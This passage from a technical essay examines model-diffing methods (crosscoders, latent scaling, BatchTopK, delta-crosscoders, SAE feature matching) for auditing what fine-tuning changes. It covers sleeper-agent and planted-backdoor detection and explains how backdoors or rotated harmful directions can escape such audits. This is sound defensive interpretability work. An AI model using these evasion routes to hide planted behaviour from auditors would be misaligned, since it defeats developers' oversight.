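The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations. The last term, weighted by λ, is the L1 penalty, which keeps the code sparse. It adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors separately. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model appear only because of this choice. If the decoders have lengths 1 and 0.1, removing the short one lowers the summed length by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined end to end, removing the short one would lower that length by only 0.005, so training would barely push it toward zero.

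The relative decoder norm sorts the latents afterwards. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compute it as

½ (1 + (‖v‖ − ‖u‖) / max(‖u‖, ‖v‖))

The score is 1 if the old model's decoder vector u is zero, 0 if the successor's vector v is zero, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Here the old model is a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the successor is its chat version. Latents scoring 0.9 or above count as chat-only, those at 0.1 or below as base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. Other papers use ‖v‖/(‖u‖ + ‖v‖), which gives the same values at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. A score of 0.9 means that v is five times as long as u under the first formula and nine times as long under the second, so thresholds for one formula can't be used with the other.

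### What the label assumes

Calling a latent chat-only assumes that if its decoder for the old model is zero, the old model lacks the concept. If the old model does lack the concept, that decoder should end up at zero, because the latent doesn't help rebuild the old model's activations. But training can also bring the decoder to zero when the old model has the concept.

The label is also reliable only if the two models' activations are similar in size. Suppose the successor's whole residual stream is five times as large as the old model's. In an RMSNorm model this can leave every output the same, but the successor's decoders must be five times as long to rebuild the activations. Every shared latent would then have a relative norm of 0.9 and count as new. Minder and colleagues saw a mild version of this in Gemma 2 2B, where the chat model's larger activations shifted the whole distribution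 of relative norms towards "chat-only".

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) rescale both models' activations to a common median length before training, which makes the comparison invariant to isotropic scaling. They also exclude any activation vector longer than twice its batch's median, because one of their models produced activations up to ten times the median, especially at the first token.

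Rescaling the whole stream doesn't correct for changes to single coordinates. In the toy update that shrank the harmfulness coordinate to a tenth of its size, a latent for harmfulness would get a relative norm of 0.05 and count as base-only, as if the successor had lost the concept. It would get that label whether or not the next layer's weights compensated for the shrinkage, even though the update makes the model comply only when they don't.

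Finally, the label belongs to a latent and not to the model, so a sparse recoding can produce a different list of new concepts.

### Rotated concepts count as shared

Because each model has its own decoder, a crosscoder can be invariant to rotation. If someone rotates the successor's activations, rotating its encoder and decoder vectors in the same way gives the same code, errors and decoder lengths, and therefore the same labels. Other invertible linear maps would change the lengths. With the rescaling step, a crosscoder has the same invariances as CKA, so it suits quantised copies whose residual stream the developer has rotated. Training only approximates this invariance, since Minder and colleagues start both models' decoders from the same random weights, which favours matching directions.

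The drawback is that a concept can change direction and still count as shared. In the toy model, harmfulness points along (0, 1). If an update reverses it to (0, −1) and leaves the weights at (2, 3), the harmful request becomes (1, −1) and its refusal score falls from 5 to −1, so the model now complies. Both decoders have length 1, so the relative norm is 0.5.

The cosine between the two decoder vectors would reveal the reversal. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these cosines peak near 1 but spread down to negative values, and they interpret the low ones as "same features, used differently". Minder and colleagues found that the cosine exceeded 0.9 for 90% of the shared latents in one Gemma crosscoder but only 61% in another, trained with a different sparsity rule. The second crosscoder had 62,373 shared latents and only 134 chat-only ones. Roughly 24,000 of the shared latents pointed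 more than 26 degrees apart in the two models. Much of this difference in direction may be noise, but an auditor who reads only the chat-only list would see none of it.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) favors retraining one dictionary at each training stage, partly because this keeps rotations visible. A crosscoder user can get some of the same information by sorting the shared latents by cosine similarity, but only if the two models share coordinates.

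### How the L1 penalty creates false new concepts

Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an equal mix of web text and chats. The crosscoder with the L1 penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents, 1,437 base-only latents and 53,569 shared ones. Many of the chat-only latents were hard to interpret, and the team traced this to two effects of the penalty.

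In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a base decoder that would have been useful. Suppose a concept points in the same direction in both models, with strength 1 in the base model and 3 in the chat model whenever it is present. Let p be the latent's contribution to the rebuilt base activation and q its contribution to the chat activation. With λ = 2, the loss is

(1 − p)² + (3 − q)² + 2(p + q)

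For the chat model, the best contribution is q = 2, which gives an error of 1 and a penalty of 4. For the base model, rebuilding the concept fully (p = 1) gives a penalty of 2, rebuilding half of it gives an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 1, for a total of 1.25, and ignoring it gives only an error of 1. Training therefore sets the base decoder to zero, and the relative norm is 1. The correct lengths, in a ratio of 3 to 1, would have given 0.83, which is outside the chat-only range.

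Latent decoupling is a form of sparse recoding. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction with strength 3. One shared latent with two decoders of length 1 has a sparsity penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) × λ = 6λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with one decoder of length 1, have a combined penalty of (3 + 3) × λ = 6λ. Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well, so their total loss is the same. If training produces the separate pair, the list of chat-only latents will include a concept that the base model also has.

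Decoupling becomes more likely when the models use a concept in overlapping but different contexts. Each crosscoder latent has one activation, which both decoders must use. To describe the overlap properly, the crosscoder therefore needs a shared latent for the common contexts and an exclusive latent for each model's remaining contexts. However, the L1 penalty is the same if it represents the concept with just two exclusive latents, one per model.

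Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose decoders had a cosine similarity above 0.9, involving only about 3% of the chat-only latents. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so some pairs reflect a real change in how the model uses an existing concept. Decoupling can also spread a concept over several base latents, which a search for pairs would miss.

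### Latent scaling

To find the false positives, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a supposedly new latent is present in the base model's activations. They take the latent's activations f and its chat decoder v, and find the multiple β that best fits the base activations over many tokens:

β_base = argmin Σ ‖βf v − x‖² = Σ f (v · x) / (‖v‖² Σ f²)

They compute β_chat the same way from y. The ratio ν = β_base/β_chat should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one equally present in both.

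In the shrinkage example, we can set f = 1 and give v a length of 2. Then β_base = (2 × 1)/4 = 0.5 and β_chat = (2 × 3)/4 = 1.5, so ν is 1/3, which recovers the true ratio of the strengths. In the decoupling example, ν is 1.

Two variants of the ratio distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. The error ratio replaces x and y with the parts of the activations that the other latents don't explain, so it is high after shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses the reconstructed activations x̂ and ŷ, so it is high after decoupling. The team counts a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

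For a latent that is either on or off, β is the concept's strength multiplied by how often the concept is present when the latent fires. A ratio of 1/3 could therefore mean that the concept is present in the base model at full strength in a third of those cases, or at a third of the strength in all of them.

Latent scaling also loses the crosscoder's invariance to rotation, because it looks for the chat model's direction v in the base model's raw activations. If the base model represents the concept just as strongly but 80 degrees away, ν is about 0.17 and the concept looks new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that dictionary methods can't currently distinguish features that fine-tuning introduced from features that the two models merely represent differently.

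An auditor who suspects a rotation could replace βv with a free vector w. The best fit to the centred base activations is w = Σ f x / Σ f², and rotating those activations doesn't change its length. But other concepts that often occur alongside the latent would also make w longer, so the test is less specific.

### What changed under BatchTopK

The team's alternative, BatchTopK, keeps only the latents with the largest values of f(‖u‖ + ‖v‖) in each batch, here 100 per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalise decoder length, so in the shrinkage example nothing pushes the base decoder towards zero, and the relative norm is the correct 0.83. It also discourages decoupling, because two active latents take two of the available places and a shared latent takes only one.

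Minder and colleagues tested both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. In the table, a latent is false if its ratio ν exceeds 0.6.

| Old model and successor | L1: labelled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
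| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical fine-tune | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model and a version with more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows are strong evidence against trusting relative norms from an L1 crosscoder. The paper reports a 0% false-positive rate for BatchTopK in the last two rows, but this is uninformative because no latents were labelled as new. In the medical fine-tune, 13 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2, and the relative norm identified none of them. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 BatchTopK latents passed the same cutoff, more than twice as many as the relative norm identified. BatchTopK therefore removes most false positives, but labelling by relative norm is still prone to missing latents.

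The number of latents that pass the test also depends heavily on the cutoff. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 982 latents had ratios below 0.6, 201 below 0.4 and 13 below 0.2. The latent in the shrinkage example, with a ratio of 1/3, passes the test used in the table but would fail with a cutoff of 0.2. An auditor should therefore report the ratio itself, not only whether a latent is "new".

A causal test also supports BatchTopK. The team added chosen latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this reduced the KL divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and those of the real chat model. Over the first nine tokens scored in each response, the half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half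 with higher norms did no better than the half with lower norms, although ranking by latent scaling did find the important latents.

Even so, the crosscoders missed much of the difference. With all the latents, each kind closed 59% of the gap over full responses, and the part of the activations they failed to rebuild contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour.

### Competition for space in the dictionary

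BatchTopK still favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. BatchTopK ranks the shared latent higher because its total reduction is 1.2, although the exclusive one reduces the error more in its own model. When the team selected latents independently for each model, the crosscoder labelled more latents as chat-only, but decoupling increased and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not.

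Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already seen the effects of this competition in L1 crosscoders. When they compared base and fine-tuned versions of a Claude model, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. The team reproduced the higher firing rate in synthetic data with 700 true features and 1,024 latents. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent is worth including only if it covers several concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites this result as a case where an apparent difference between models comes partly from how researchers trained the dictionary.

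As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. These have the same decoder vector in both models and a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times as large as that of the other latents, so they can fire often and absorb what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents became much easier to interpret. The team then compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the phrase or the tag. The team calls these results preliminary, and it already knew which differences to look for.

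This repair assumes that the two models share coordinates. A latent with one common decoder can't describe a concept that points in different directions in the two models, so the designated latents would be of little use for a rotated copy or a model retrained from scratch. The paper mentions the option of giving the two decoders equal lengths but separate directions, which would avoid the problem.

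### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary before training. In their comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, they reserved 5% of the 131,072 latents for reconstructing Llama's activations and another 5% for Qwen's, and the two models shared the remaining 90%. A reserved latent's decoder weights for the other model are exactly zero. In the ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 most one-sided latents for each model had substantial decoder weights for the other.

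However, a zero that the design imposes is not evidence that the models differ. Even if the two models were identical, each would have about 6,550 reserved latents, which could only describe things that both models contain. The paper reports this kind of trouble in early tests on base models and their fine-tunes, which produced "mirror features", similar exclusive latents for both models.

They therefore test exclusivity separately. They learn an affine map (a linear map plus a translation) from one model's activations to the other's, and use it to translate a latent's decoder vector. They then steer each model by adding its version of the vector to its activations while it answers open-ended prompts. A language model rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent whose effect doesn't transfer at all scores 5.

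This test ignores any difference between the models that an affine map can undo, including rotation and shear. It gives wrong results when the learned map is poor. Training the map on squared error prioritizes high-variance directions, so a rare concept can score 5 because the map failed to transfer it. In one of the paper's examples, a Llama latent made the model talk about floating islands, while the transferred vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The latent received the maximum score, but it is hard to believe that Qwen has no representation of floating islands.

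The paper's formula also adds the map's translation to each transferred vector. A direction is a difference between two activations, so the translation should cancel out. If the code follows the formula, every transferred vector has the same unwanted shift, which would make latents look more exclusive than they are.

Reserved latents received a score of 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder, while shared latents scored about the same in both designs. In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts placed in the wrong group, and others matched no concept. The paper presents this as a good trade for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than following a false lead.

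The trade-off is reasonable if someone checks the latents that the method flags. On the real models, the paper reports that most of the exclusive latents did not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. But the method also found an unexpected latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. The more specific political latents in the Llama–Qwen comparison did not appear in every training run.

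### Small changes from narrow fine-tunes

A narrow fine-tune, such as one that teaches a single false fact, poses the opposite problem to a comparison of unrelated models. It may change the activations only slightly, and a crosscoder loses little by ignoring a small change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

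‖(y − x) − Σ fⱼ(vⱼ − uⱼ)‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of latents that the team does not set aside as shared, so any difference between the models must pass through those latents. To make the differences larger, the team also has both models answer the same prompts and runs each answer through both models.

Subtracting x from y assumes that the two models share coordinates, so the method suits a fine-tune and its parent but not a rotated copy. It gains sensitivity by giving up an invariance that ordinary crosscoders have.

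Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, also give up invariance, but with a simpler method: they train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on y − x. It recovered 88% of the KL gap between Gemma's base and chat models, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. For models with a common ancestor, this improvement seems well worth the lost invariance.

Kassem and colleagues tested their method on ten models with planted behaviours, including false beliefs, harmful advice, a secret word and a hidden preference for cats. They counted a method as successful on a model if it found a latent that they could validate both by steering and by inspecting the text that activates it most.

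| Method | Planted behaviours found |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Designated shared latents | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 of 10 |

These figures measure recall, since each failure is a planted behaviour that the method missed, though the paper calls these failures "method-level" false positives. The paper also lists five successes for BatchTopK with 200 active latents but counts four. Neither issue changes the ranking.

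There is less evidence on real false positives. The team ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the relative norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is a weak test, because y − x is exactly zero for identical models given the same text. Comparing a model with its harmless fine-tune would be more informative, since an auditor has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

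For each planted behaviour, the team examined the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms. In most cases only the top one had a systematic effect, so an auditor who followed up all three would often find two false leads, though checking so few takes little effort. The team included the fine-tuning data in training by default when it was available. An outside auditor often can't do this, but the team reports similar results without the data.

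### New concept or stronger use of an old one

If a latent has a zero decoder in the old model but a latent-scaling ratio well above zero, the successor is using an existing concept more strongly or more often. The same is true if a base-only latent points in nearly the same direction as the first. With an L1 crosscoder, this should be the default interpretation until latent scaling rules it out.

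As another check, Kassem and colleagues steered the original models by adding the latents they had found to the models' activations. The model without the planted belief about baking then endorsed the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Latents from models trained on harmful advice also caused misaligned answers in the original models. The later layers of the original models could evidently already act on these directions, which fine-tuning had made active. The cat preference transferred less well, as steering the original model mostly made it talk more about animals in general.

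If the harmful behaviour uses mechanisms that the old model already had, a developer who returns to the old version removes the trigger but not the capacity, and another fine-tune or an adversarial prompt might activate it again.

Even when a latent passes every test, this shows only that the representation is exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and not in Llama, but they stress that this doesn't mean Llama lacks knowledge of the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends treating all exclusive features as hypotheses until further tests confirm them.

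### When a planted behaviour stays hidden

Conversely, an empty list of exclusive latents does not show that the update added nothing. The medical fine-tune and the BatchTopK results on planted behaviours show how easily the list can miss an added behaviour. A behaviour that affects few tokens contributes little to the reconstruction error, so the dictionary may never include a latent for it. A behaviour that works by rotating an existing direction can have a latent that still counts as shared.

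The choice of text and layer can also hide a behaviour. If a backdoor changes the activations only when a trigger is present, a crosscoder trained on text without the trigger can't learn that change. If the fine-tune changed only later layers, the activations at the chosen layer are the same as before. Other tools miss some changes too. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compared methods on models with planted backdoors and found that none was best in every setting. The method that did best in 10 of 12 settings uses differences in the weights, but it can't detect a fine-tune that changes only the weights that read from the residual stream.

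An auditor can estimate the risk that the crosscoder will miss a harmful behaviour by planting a harmless one, about as rare and narrow, in a copy of the successor and retraining the crosscoder with that copy. If the crosscoder misses the planted behaviour, its failure to find a harmful one in the real successor is very weak evidence that none exists.

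## Matching features learned separately in each model

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. An auditor who already has a sparse autoencoder for the old model can instead train a second one on the successor and match the latents, or run the existing autoencoder on the successor's activations. Either way, the auditor has to decide what counts as the same feature, and the usual criteria differ greatly in which changes they ignore.

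### What counts as a match

Suppose latent i of the old dictionary has decoder direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ on each token, and latent j of the new dictionary has dⱼ′ and fⱼ′.

| Criterion | What it computes | What it ignores | What it reacts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | cosine of dᵢ and dⱼ′, often with a threshold of 0.7 | the order of the latents, and when and how strongly they fire | any rotation of the successor's activations |
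| Firing pattern | correlation of fᵢ and fⱼ′ over the same tokens | the order of the latents, their directions, and positive rescaling | changes in when a latent fires |
| Reconstruction | share of the successor's variance that the old dictionary explains | which latents do the explaining | rotation, rescaling and translation |

The toy update reversed the harmfulness direction and made the model comply. A dictionary trained on that successor would still have a latent that fires on harmful requests exactly as before, so comparing firing patterns would miss the change. The decoder cosine would be −1, which correctly indicates a change. If the developer instead rotated a copy's residual stream before quantisation, decoder cosines would wrongly indicate a change, while firing patterns would correctly show none.

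Reconstruction misses changes in how the model combines old features. If an update makes requests for poisons activate a latent for complying with the user, the old dictionary can still reconstruct every activation, because it already has one latent for such requests and another for compliance.

Which latents match also depends on the pairing rule. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine, while a simpler rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbour and allows repeats. Suppose the old dictionary has one latent for weapons, and the new one has perpendicular latents for firearms and explosives, with the old direction halfway between them. Each new latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the old one, just over the threshold. Both match under the nearest-neighbour rule, but one of them counts as new under one-to-one pairing. If the new dictionary splits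 weapons three ways, the cosines fall to 0.58 and the weapons feature seems to have disappeared, although the model may not have changed.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Many features can fail to match even when the model has not changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same latent in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. For a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of 131,000 latents were shared, so comparing the model with itself in this way would leave about 92,000 unmatched. A smaller dictionary for Pythia-160M reached 42%.

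Many of these latents look meaningful. One Pythia dictionary had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given that description predicted well when the latent would fire. The latent's cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was 0.10. If the second dictionary had come from a successor model, someone could easily have written a convincing report that the update had removed a legal concept.

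In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the noise for individual latents. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, using the TopK rule, which keeps only the k most active latents on each token (here k = 64). For each latent, they counted how many of the other dictionaries had a decoder vector that matched it at the 0.7 threshold. On average, about 75% did. This is much higher than the Llama figure, but the model and the dictionary are smaller and the criterion leaves out the encoder. About half of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, while 8 to 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Training for ten times as long, on 10 billion tokens, still left about 8% of latents unstable.

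An auditor can use these recurrence rates to set a noise floor for each latent. Suppose a latent recurs in a share p of the old model's dictionaries. If the successor is unchanged and its dictionaries vary just as much, the latent is missing from all of n new dictionaries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.95 and three new dictionaries, that probability is one in 8,000. Roughly 8,000 latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries are that stable, so the auditor should expect about one false alarm among them. With p = 0.5 the probability is one in eight, so a missing latent is weak evidence that the model changed. Both studies kept the training data and its order fixed, so the noise in an ordinary audit is probably higher.

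This procedure is weakest for rare behaviours. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Most unstable latents seem unimportant. Their descriptions tend to concern word fragments and capital letters, and masking them damaged the model's predictions much less than masking stable latents, even when four times as many unstable ones were masked. But a latent for a rare harmful behaviour could easily be among them.

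A sensible description doesn't show that an unmatched latent is a real feature of the model either. The team also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic interpretation gave many of those latents high scores, even though almost none of them recurred reliably.

### When only the subspace recurs

Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable latents describe the same region of activation space in different ways. If several features lie in one plane, many sets of directions can describe that plane about equally well, and each training run may learn a different set. In a synthetic test with 32 dimensions, they placed 80 features in general positions and 20 in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

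In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents captured other runs' unstable latents nearly as well as their own. Comparing subspaces therefore ignores much of the recoding that would count as change in a latent-by-latent comparison.

Comparing the subspaces that unstable latents span also misses many more differences between models. In GPT-2, the unstable latents had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they use) of about 450 to 500, or 59 to 65% of the model's 768 dimensions. Two subspaces that large overlap heavily by chance, and a successor could gain a harmful direction inside such a subspace without changing the subspace.

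A narrower check is to rebuild an unmatched latent's direction from a few old latents. If two or three are enough, recoding is the likely explanation. The number has to stay small because 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions can together rebuild almost any direction.

### One direction that dominates the comparison

On average, the reproducible latents are the ones that matter to the model. But Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found the reverse among the most important latents. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second dictionary for the same model, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Comparing only the most important latents to save time would therefore wrongly suggest that almost everything had changed.

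The cause is massive activations, a few coordinates that reach very large values at a few token positions, often the first token. In the middle layers of the models studied, between 70 and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component.

TopK dictionaries can rebuild the dominant direction in many ways. Suppose the direction is (1, 0, 0) and the activation is (12, 0, 0). One dictionary might use latents along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with strength 10, so that their second coordinates cancel. Another might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) with the same strengths. Both rebuild the activation exactly, but every cosine between the two pairs is 0.36, so no latents match. Setting one latent in the first dictionary to zero leaves (6, −8, 0), which has a large component absent from the original activation. This explains why such latents look so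 important. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction, and this alone caused 88 to 100% of the damage.

An L1 penalty is lower for a single aligned latent, whose strength is 12, than for the pair, whose strengths add up to 20. Adding such a penalty to GPT-2's TopK dictionary raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6% to 95%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. In crosscoders, however, which learn one dictionary jointly for both models, the L1 penalty produces false new concepts.

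The result also depends on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's activation with another of its positive values instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents had a match. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% did, so setting latents to zero doesn't fully explain the problem.

Reconstruction scores suffer as well. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the dictionary rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

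unexplained share of the rest ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction accounts for a share w of about 99.89% of the total variance, so a dictionary that captured only this direction would score about 99.89%. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. An auditor who runs an old dictionary on a successor should therefore report the score with this direction excluded.

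To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction from the activations, train the dictionary on the remainder, and then add the direction back. In the models with unreliable rankings, this raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, leaving out latents with a squared cosine of 0.01 or more to the dominant direction worked about as well. Neither remedy removes the ordinary noise floor. Across GPT-2's whole dictionary, 47% of latents had a match before the repair and 44% after it.

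Crosscoders have the same problem. Delisle and Tan trained them on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, including two identical copies of one layer and two checkpoints of one training run. Only 3–4% of the top 50 latents recurred across seeds, and removing the dominant direction from both inputs raised this to 83–93%. The percentage for the whole dictionary again barely changed, going from 70% to 66% for the two checkpoints.

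In another of the pairs, the second input was a copy of the first with the dominant component doubled. After this repair removes that component from both, the inputs are identical, so the dictionary can't represent the only difference between them. The auditor has to compare the removed components separately. They may well matter, since massive activations help control which tokens attention heads attend to.

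The checkpoint pair also shows that a training setting can change which latents count as exclusive. With the weakest of three L1 penalties, 13.4% of the crosscoder's latents belonged only to the earlier checkpoint, compared with 0.1% under the strongest. TopK crosscoders had none.

### Does a rotation connect separately trained models?

All these comparisons involve dictionaries for one model, or for closely related activations. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds, and a much smaller transformer trained to match brackets. McCann concludes that separately trained models of the same architecture compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a random rotation.

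In most of the intermediate layers of Pythia, at least 99% of latents matched a latent in the other seed's dictionary with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. But when McCann ran one seed's dictionary on another seed's activations, the explained variance fell as low as −2.11. An explained variance of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average activation. When McCann first aligned the two models' activations with a Procrustes rotation, the same dictionary's explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

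McCann interprets the result to mean that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. This is hard to accept, because an encoder and its decoder work in the same coordinates. If the activations of two models differ by a random rotation, their features should too, and the decoder cosines should fall to chance level, which is about 0.16 for the best match among 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions. The observed cosines above 0.9 probably came from something other than the models' features.

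If all the dictionaries began with the same random decoder vectors and moved only a little in training, their decoders would resemble each other whatever the models had learned. The paper doesn't state how McCann initialised them, but the Pythia data came to only about 65,000 tokens, compared with the billion that Gerasimov and colleagues used, so the decoders may have moved little. In an earlier case, Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped another team match features across layers.

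This explanation is a guess, but it is easy to test. If it is right, most latents will match the latent with the same index in the other dictionary, and the high cosines will disappear when each dictionary is initialised with a different random seed. Anyone who initialises a successor's dictionary from the old one should run the same check, because some of the matches will come from the initialisation.

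The recovery after rotation is also weaker evidence because a rotation that only lines up the main axes of variance could account for most of it. As a control on the small model, McCann fed the dictionaries random Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. These data contain none of the model's features beyond their effect on the covariance, but the explained variance was still 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for the rotated activations.

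Firing patterns are a stricter test. Between Pythia seeds, the average correlation between the activations of the same latent rose from 0.01–0.08 before the rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it. This supports the advice to try a rotation before concluding that two separately trained models have different features, but the correlations are still far too low to show that their features are the same.

### How much of the fitted rotation is real?

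Procrustes alignment always returns a rotation, whether or not one relates the two models. It minimises squared error, so directions with high variance determine the fit. In directions where the activations barely vary, almost any rotation fits equally well, so the result depends mostly on noise.

In McCann's small model, each activation at the input is the sum of one of nine token vectors and a six-number code for position, so the activations vary in at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. McCann compared two checkpoints of one run and measured the fitted rotation's distance from the identity, the rotation that changes nothing. At the input, the distance was 10.4, close to the 11.3 expected for a random rotation, but the old dictionary still explained at least 90% of the variance without any correction. It would have fit poorly if the directions in use had been rotated almost at random, so most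 of the fitted rotation must affect directions that the activations don't use.

The later layers of Pythia-70m use more dimensions, but the same concern applies to the weaker dimensions. In the middle layers of the larger Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found more than 90% of the variance in one direction, which leaves less than 10% for the other 767 directions. Fitting the rotation separately on two halves of the text would show which parts of the rotation are reproducible.

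McCann's claim that the Pythia rotations are uniformly random rests partly on their average distance from the identity, which was 31.99 against a predicted 32.00. For a rotation R in d dimensions, the squared distance is 2d − 2 tr R, where tr R is the sum of the diagonal entries, so the distance shows only that this sum is close to zero.

McCann also found that the eigenvalues of R were spread as evenly as those of a random rotation, with a p-value of about 1. But a matrix that moves each coordinate one place along, and the last to the front, would pass both this test and the distance test without being random, because its eigenvalues are perfectly evenly spaced and its distance is exactly 32. McCann separately ruled out that the rotations are close to a reordering of coordinates, but the same shift expressed in other axes would pass that test too.

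Separately trained models may still differ by a nearly random rotation, since their random initial weights favour no particular axes. De Varda and colleagues measured a small agreement between native axes, which suggests that the rotation isn't exactly random, but McCann's tests probably wouldn't detect a departure this small.

### Checkpoints of one run

McCann also compared layer 3 of one Pythia-70m run at step 3,000 and at the final step, 143,000. A dictionary scored 0.91 on its own checkpoint, −0.86 on the other, and 0.73 there after a fitted rotation. This suggests that, even within one run, training rotates the residual stream enough that a dictionary from one checkpoint fails on the other.

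However, the rotation is far from random. Its distance from the identity was 16.81, which by the formula above gives an average diagonal entry of 0.72. A typical axis turned by roughly 44 degrees, whereas a random rotation would turn it by about 90. McCann describes this as half of what separates two seeds, but the checkpoints still share much of their coordinate system. The starting checkpoint also comes only 2% of the way through training. In the small model, two checkpoints from the second half of a run needed much less correction, with explained variance of 0.90 to 0.95 before the rotation and 0.98 to 0.999 after it.

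McCann's own post on the work, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), calls the checkpoint result "the most dubious part of the experiment" because it comes from one layer, one seed and one pair of checkpoints. Important controls are also missing. McCann centres the activations before fitting the rotation, so a shift in their average might explain part of the recovery. An auditor who repeats the experiment should report the score after centring alone, after centring and rotation, and for Gaussian data with the same covariance.

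### Dictionaries that survive fine-tuning

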